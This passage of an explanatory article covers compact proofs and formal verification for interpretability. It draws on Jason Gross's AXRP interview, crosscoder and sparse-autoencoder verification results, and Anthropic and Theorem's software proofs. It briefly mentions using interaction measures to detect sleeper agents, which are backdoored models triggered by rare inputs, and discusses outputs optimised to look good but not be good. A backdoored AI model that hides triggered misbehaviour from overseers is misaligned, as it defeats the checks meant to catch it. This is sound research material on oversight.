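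| Features | Features squared | Proof length compared with brute force |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 6.4 billion | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 8% |
| 3.9 million | 15 trillion | about the same |
| 10 million | 100 trillion | almost 7 times as long |

The first row has eight features for each unit of width, the highest ratio in the TinyStories experiments. At that ratio, the proof would be about 100 times shorter than brute force. The saving can disappear in a small model. The TinyStories model has a width of 768, so the first calculation alone would take about 38 million operations per token with a vocabulary of 50,000. Running the whole model, which has about 33 million parameters, takes roughly as much computation.

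So for a large model, the proof can be shorter than brute force, but only with so few features that the bound is vacuous. Gross thought the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the number of features was close to the number of data points. With as many features as tokens, the interaction check in this example would take 15 trillion times as long as brute force.

The count may also be too favourable. It assumes that one check of each pair is enough for the whole dataset, but the experiments use a different dominant feature for each token, which the proof doesn't yet allow. The researchers think they may be able to extend the proof, because the same features tend to dominate together on different tokens. However, any extra work for each token would add to the part of the proof that grows with the dataset.

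Beating brute force is also less significant here than it was for Max-of-K. At K = 20, brute force was physically infeasible, and the compact proof covered every possible input. The crosscoder proof covers only the texts in the dataset, because it needs a list of feature strengths for each one. Training a model already involves running it on its training texts, so a developer with enough compute to train it could also prove its loss on those texts by brute force.

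### Certificates for individual layers

Work outside the compact proofs programme has run into a similar limit. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used formal verification to test two kinds of stand-in network that researchers use to interpret language models: sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the activations at a single layer from a short list of features, and transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer. Researchers usually check these stand-ins on ordinary text, but Ladner and Althoff wanted a guarantee that also covered altered text.

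They first showed that small changes in wording can change the interpretation. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, compared the 20 most active features before and after, and divided the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. This ratio, averaged across layers, ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. For the sparse autoencoders of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, it was 0.37 after a synonym replacement and 0.13 after a full paraphrase.

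To certify a stand-in, Ladner and Althoff define a continuous region of activations around a sentence that includes its variants with synonyms swapped in. A verifier then proves an upper limit on how much the stand-in can differ from the layer it represents anywhere in that region. They also search for inputs that maximize the difference, which gives a lower limit on the worst case. In GPT-2, both limits rise in later layers, so the growing error is real and not just a result of a loose proof. Ladner and Althoff consider the stand-ins for later layers arguably too inaccurate to interpret.

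Training the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the certified limit by about 90% for the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, and the average number of active features fell by 81% to 13.9. But the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 for every input in the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changes for 21% of the single-synonym replacements.

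These certificates do not combine into a guarantee for the whole model. Such a guarantee would require following the region of possible inputs from the first layer through every attention and MLP layer, which current verifiers can't do for a full language model. Ladner and Althoff instead build a new region at each layer from the activations of sample variants. A certificate for layer 6 holds for everything inside its region, but there is no proof that all the variants covered at the input are still inside that region at layer 6.

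## Gross's replies: what the program is for if large models stay out of reach

Gross largely accepts the objection. When Filan asked whether to expect compact proofs about models like GPT-4 or DeepSeek R1, Gross said that realistically we shouldn't, at least for models as companies now train and deploy them. The exception is a proof that runs the model on nearly everything and merges a few almost identical cases, such as two texts that differ only in whether one word is capitalized. Even if every text in the dataset could be paired this way, the proof would only be half as long. Gross expects most interpretability more ambitious than this to destroy the bound.

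Some architectures make brute-force proofs shorter. By Gross's figures, DeepSeek-V3 has 600 to 700 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion on each token, so the record of running it is roughly a sixteenth as long as it would be if it used every parameter. But this only reduces the length by a fixed factor, and the proof still grows with every text in the dataset.

However, Gross sees no fundamental obstacle if developers are willing to change the model. This would take a lot of work, and Gross suggests it for extremely high-stakes uses.

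### Changing the model to fit the explanation

The mildest change is to fine-tune the network (train it a little further) to suppress the small leftovers that do nothing. Gross was advising projects on this in early 2025. Dealing with noise from circuits that are useful elsewhere would mean rearranging the network so that its directions overlap by a known amount. The most radical option is to work out the principles the model follows and have an AI write a new version from scratch that is easier to prove things about. Gross told Filan that developers "absolutely shouldn't" commit to deploying a messy system exactly as it is and only then try to prove something about it.

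Max-of-K suggests that the mildest change can be made with almost no loss of performance, since the network probably works better with only the rank-one piece of its QK circuit. Removing the rest would eliminate the noise in the attention scores, so the bound on that noise would fall from 97 to zero. As a rough estimate, the guarantee from the proofs that handle this noise with the least computation would rise from 31.6% to about 70%, which the basic sub-cubic proof already achieves by multiplying out the matrices.

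The closest results on language models leave the model itself unchanged. *Interactions between crosscoder features* retrains the crosscoder with a penalty, and Ladner and Althoff retrained a sparse autoencoder. Gross and colleagues cite earlier work on training networks to be easier to verify, but it concerns local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change the answer.

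Nobody knows how much performance a language model would lose if it were trained to make compact proofs possible. The modular addition network gives reason for caution, because each of its neurons needs two features at once. A penalty that forced the network itself to use one feature per neuron would make it learn another method, which might not work as well.

A proof about the altered model is still useful if the altered model is the one people use. Because the theorem is about performance, a tight bound would also show that the change did little damage on the task in the theorem. But people want a language model for a wide range of tasks, and the developer would have to rely on ordinary testing for tasks the theorem doesn't cover. Rewriting the model from scratch would also require someone to first understand the original well enough to write down its principles, and interpretability can't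 yet provide that understanding for a large model.

### Proof length as a grade

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and became a way of measuring explanations. Proofs were very hard to get, but interpretability researchers could already learn from the attempt where to direct their effort.

Gross wanted a measure that a powerful optimiser couldn't game. OpenAI, for example, once used one language model to label another's neurons, and Gross finds it hard to say how far to trust the labels. If an AI produced a proof instead, researchers could grade its understanding by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound, without trusting the AI.

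Causal scrubbing, an earlier test of explanations, can pass an uninformative one. A researcher states which parts of a network produce a behaviour, the test randomises everything else, and the explanation passes if the behaviour persists. The explanation "the whole network produces it" passes perfectly, because nothing is left to randomise.

Penalising long explanations is hard. Counting the parts an explanation uses would tie it to the network's own way of dividing up the computation, and a single part could have the job "run the whole network". Filan suggested compressing the explanation, as in a zip file, and counting the bits. But for a network that finds the maximum perfectly, the shortest description is "it computes the maximum", which doesn't explain how the network does it.

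A compact proof closes this loophole because it has to check the description against the weights. Without an account of the mechanism, the only way to check the one-line description is to run the model on every input, so the description doesn't shorten the proof.

Gross still considers causal scrubbing "pretty great" and thinks a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like it. This version would also count the computation needed to check that the explanation matches the network and to work out what the explanation predicts.

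### The grade for current interpretability

Gross told Filan that, judged strictly by compact proofs, the interpretability everyone is doing is "horrible". It can perhaps do slightly better than brute force with a long proof, or give a slightly non-vacuous bound with a short one. Researchers are nowhere close to being sure that a network will never do a particular thing. But Gross thinks they are doing decently well at a different goal, discovering meaningful structure.

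Gross illustrates the difference with human growth. A biologist can explain growth by describing the processes that cause it. But to prove that a particular person will grow, the biologist would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts like a lethal poison. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time studying the structure a network has and little time ruling out other structure.

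The grade also favours methods that cover a whole network and a whole dataset. Explaining a small part of a network on a small set of inputs scores low, because running that part on those inputs takes little compute anyway. Sparse autoencoders describe single layers but not how one layer leads to the next. As Gross understands it, much of the work on connecting their features shows which features affect which, but not how to calculate one from another, so it can't replace any of the model's computation. In early 2025 Gross gave the highest marks to crosscoders and to attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations.

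### Does a hard proof mean poor understanding?

In their appendix, Gross and colleagues argue that "challenges in proofs are in fact challenges in understanding networks". If so, the failure to scale is mainly a finding about interpretability, and the measure is working.

They have some evidence for this. For each Max-of-K proof, they counted how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is right. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, one for every logit on every sequence. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³. So the shorter proofs tend to leave less unexplained. The researchers also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about how the OV circuit copies tokens, which they don't fully understand. Gross said on AXRP that every obstacle to shortening a proof had turned out to be something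 the researchers didn't understand.

But the same paper speculates that small errors often stay small without any short explanation. If so, some of the proofs could not be shortened by any insight. The argument in the appendix would then hold only if "understanding" includes ruling out every possible poison, which is much more than most researchers mean by the word. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

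*Evaluating Explanations* assesses compact proofs favourably. It compares them with three other interpretability methods on a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. Compact proofs do well on falsifiability and on being hard to vary, meaning that small changes to an explanation make it less accurate or more complicated. They are also the only one of the four methods to get even a middling mark for appealing to general laws. However, one of the paper's two authors, Louis Jaburi, also worked on the group-operation proofs. The paper also describes scaling to much larger models as an open problem.

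### Grading when every bound is vacuous

If every explanation of a language model gives a vacuous bound, the bounds can't show which explanation is better. Even an accurate explanation can give a vacuous bound, as one did for the group-operation networks.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* offers a way around this by examining the separate errors that make up the bound. The researchers wanted to measure how much a crosscoder leaves unexplained, and did not expect a useful bound from the crosscoder alone. Even if a crosscoder reconstructed every activation perfectly, which would make the explanation complete by the usual measure, a proof would still need to bound the interactions between features.

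The researchers tested whether their measure of interaction reflects what the model does. In an ordinary crosscoder, removing the dominant feature at each neuron in the second layer hurt performance three times as much as removing the next largest. With a mild penalty on interactions, the ratio rose to eight. Tests with an established measure, which takes exponentially more computation, gave qualitatively similar results. The researchers also found early signs that strong interactions could help detect sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a rare trigger appears.

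So the separate errors are informative even when the total is useless, but they are easier to game than a proved bound. For example, the strong penalty reduced the interaction error but made the crosscoder less faithful to the model. The total bound would in principle expose such a trade-off, because it includes all the errors. But it also depends heavily on how errors could grow from layer to layer, which Gross considers uninteresting because it is similar in every network.

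### Which theorem to prove

Even a short proof with a tight bound is only as useful as its theorem. Gross told Filan that the first theorem to prove about a large model would concern its perplexity on its training task, a measure of how well it predicts text. Filan objected that such a theorem wouldn't help with two of the hardest problems in AI safety: rare inputs that lead to catastrophe, and outputs that look good but aren't.

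To cover rare inputs, Gross would widen the distribution to all sequences up to a certain length. The theorem could then be that a second model, when asked whether the first model's output is something like a bomb recipe, answers no. Gross thinks the second model needn't be very trustworthy, because researchers would learn from a compact enough proof about the parts of the first model that matter for safety.

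A model's average performance over so many sequences would be almost no guide to its performance on real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. If sensible text allows 100 choices for each token, there are 10²⁰⁰ sensible sequences, or one in 10²⁷⁰ of the total. A model could fail on all of them and still have a nearly perfect average, so the theorem would have to hold for every sequence. Gross says the same proof strategies can handle such a claim, but that the bounds might be much worse.

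This choice of theorem creates two further problems. The crosscoder proof covers only the texts in its dataset, not all sequences. The judge is itself a neural network, so the proof would have to cover the judge's computation too.

Gross hopes that people could identify outputs that only look good by reading the proof. A compact proof should reveal the main reasons the outputs look good, so a reader could tell whether they really are good. Gross worries about a gap between looking good and being good mainly when a lot of optimisation has gone into making something look good. Filan replied that a very capable AI will involve a lot of optimisation anyway. Gross said that a compact proof would then give us a general understanding of optimisers far beyond what we have now. This made Filan "way more pessimistic" about getting such a proof, and Gross agreed that pessimism was warranted.

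### Are the hopes contradictory?

Gross gave an example of how much a modest theorem can establish. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run any code in the browser could make it print without a click, so the proof also rules out such attacks.

Filan worried that the plan for large models involves "two contradictory assumptions", but did not spell them out. One reading is that compact proofs are valuable because they take such deep understanding, yet researchers hope to get the benefits on large models without reaching that understanding. They would use proofs about small networks to learn what good interpretability requires, then apply the lessons to large models without proving anything.

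Gross replied that some benefits, such as learning what an explanation leaves out, don't require a finished proof. The crosscoder results support this. But the guarantee does require a proof, as Gross's own example shows. If unwanted printing is only very rare, an attack may still be possible, and Gross said that rarity "doesn't actually give you the property that you want".

### Proving things about what AI writes

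Gross thinks people who want guarantees should usually prove things about an AI's outputs rather than about the AI itself. In a critical system, a general language model is slow to run and hard to prove anything about. A coding model could write a much smaller program to do the job, along with a proof that the program behaves correctly.

Filan pointed out that planes still have pilots and airports still have controllers, apparently because people do these jobs better than any program we could verify. Some critical jobs may likewise need a messy, general system. Gross found this plausible, but hoped that future AI might be able to write proofs even about such systems.

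Proofs about software are usually long but not deep. Gross estimated that they take 10 to 100 lines per line of code, so a proof about Linux, which has 30 million lines, could run to three billion. AI makes it practical to write proofs this long. A proof assistant can check them, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

On the podcast, Gross announced plans for a start-up with Rajashree Agrawal, a coauthor of the original paper. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists the two as having founded Theorem in 2025. In VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*, Gross says the company differs from its competitors in focusing on software oversight. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a company project that translated material from one proof assistant to another and verified the result 350 times faster than people could by hand.

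In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published a much larger project, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Gross and Agrawal co-wrote Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which describes the work. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

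The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Such testing covers only a sample of possible inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 test programs, the proofs show that no input under 64 MB can cause a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). The proofs assume a simplified model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor.

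An input of nearly 64 MB has more than 500 million bits, so testing every such input by brute force would take more than 2^500,000,000 runs. These proofs therefore avoid brute force on a far larger scale than the Max-of-20 proof does. But they are about ordinary programs, which people write in separate parts with known purposes. They don't show how Claude works or what it will do next. Much of what people ask of a language model, such as advice, is also not a program.

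The project suggests that AI could take over writing compact proofs about neural networks. Automating this work would not by itself tighten the bounds, because the AI would still need a short reason why the errors stay small.

### What a checked proof leaves out

In *The proof is in the spec*, a post on the blog of the software verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a more general criticism of AI-written proofs. They discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise some of the company's own code, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They agree that the bugs were real but say that this doesn't establish that the code is correct. A proof covers only the mathematical model of the code and the specification, which is the precise statement of what the code should do. As proofs get easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the bottleneck.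 Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem avoid part of this problem because they are about the compiled code itself. Their specification is also simple. It mainly requires the program not to crash, so a library that returned wrong answers could still meet it.

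For a language model, the specification is much harder to write. Nobody knows how to express "does not manipulate the user" as a mathematical condition on a model's outputs, so Gross relies on another model to judge them. A proof that the judge always approves the outputs would not show that the judge is right.
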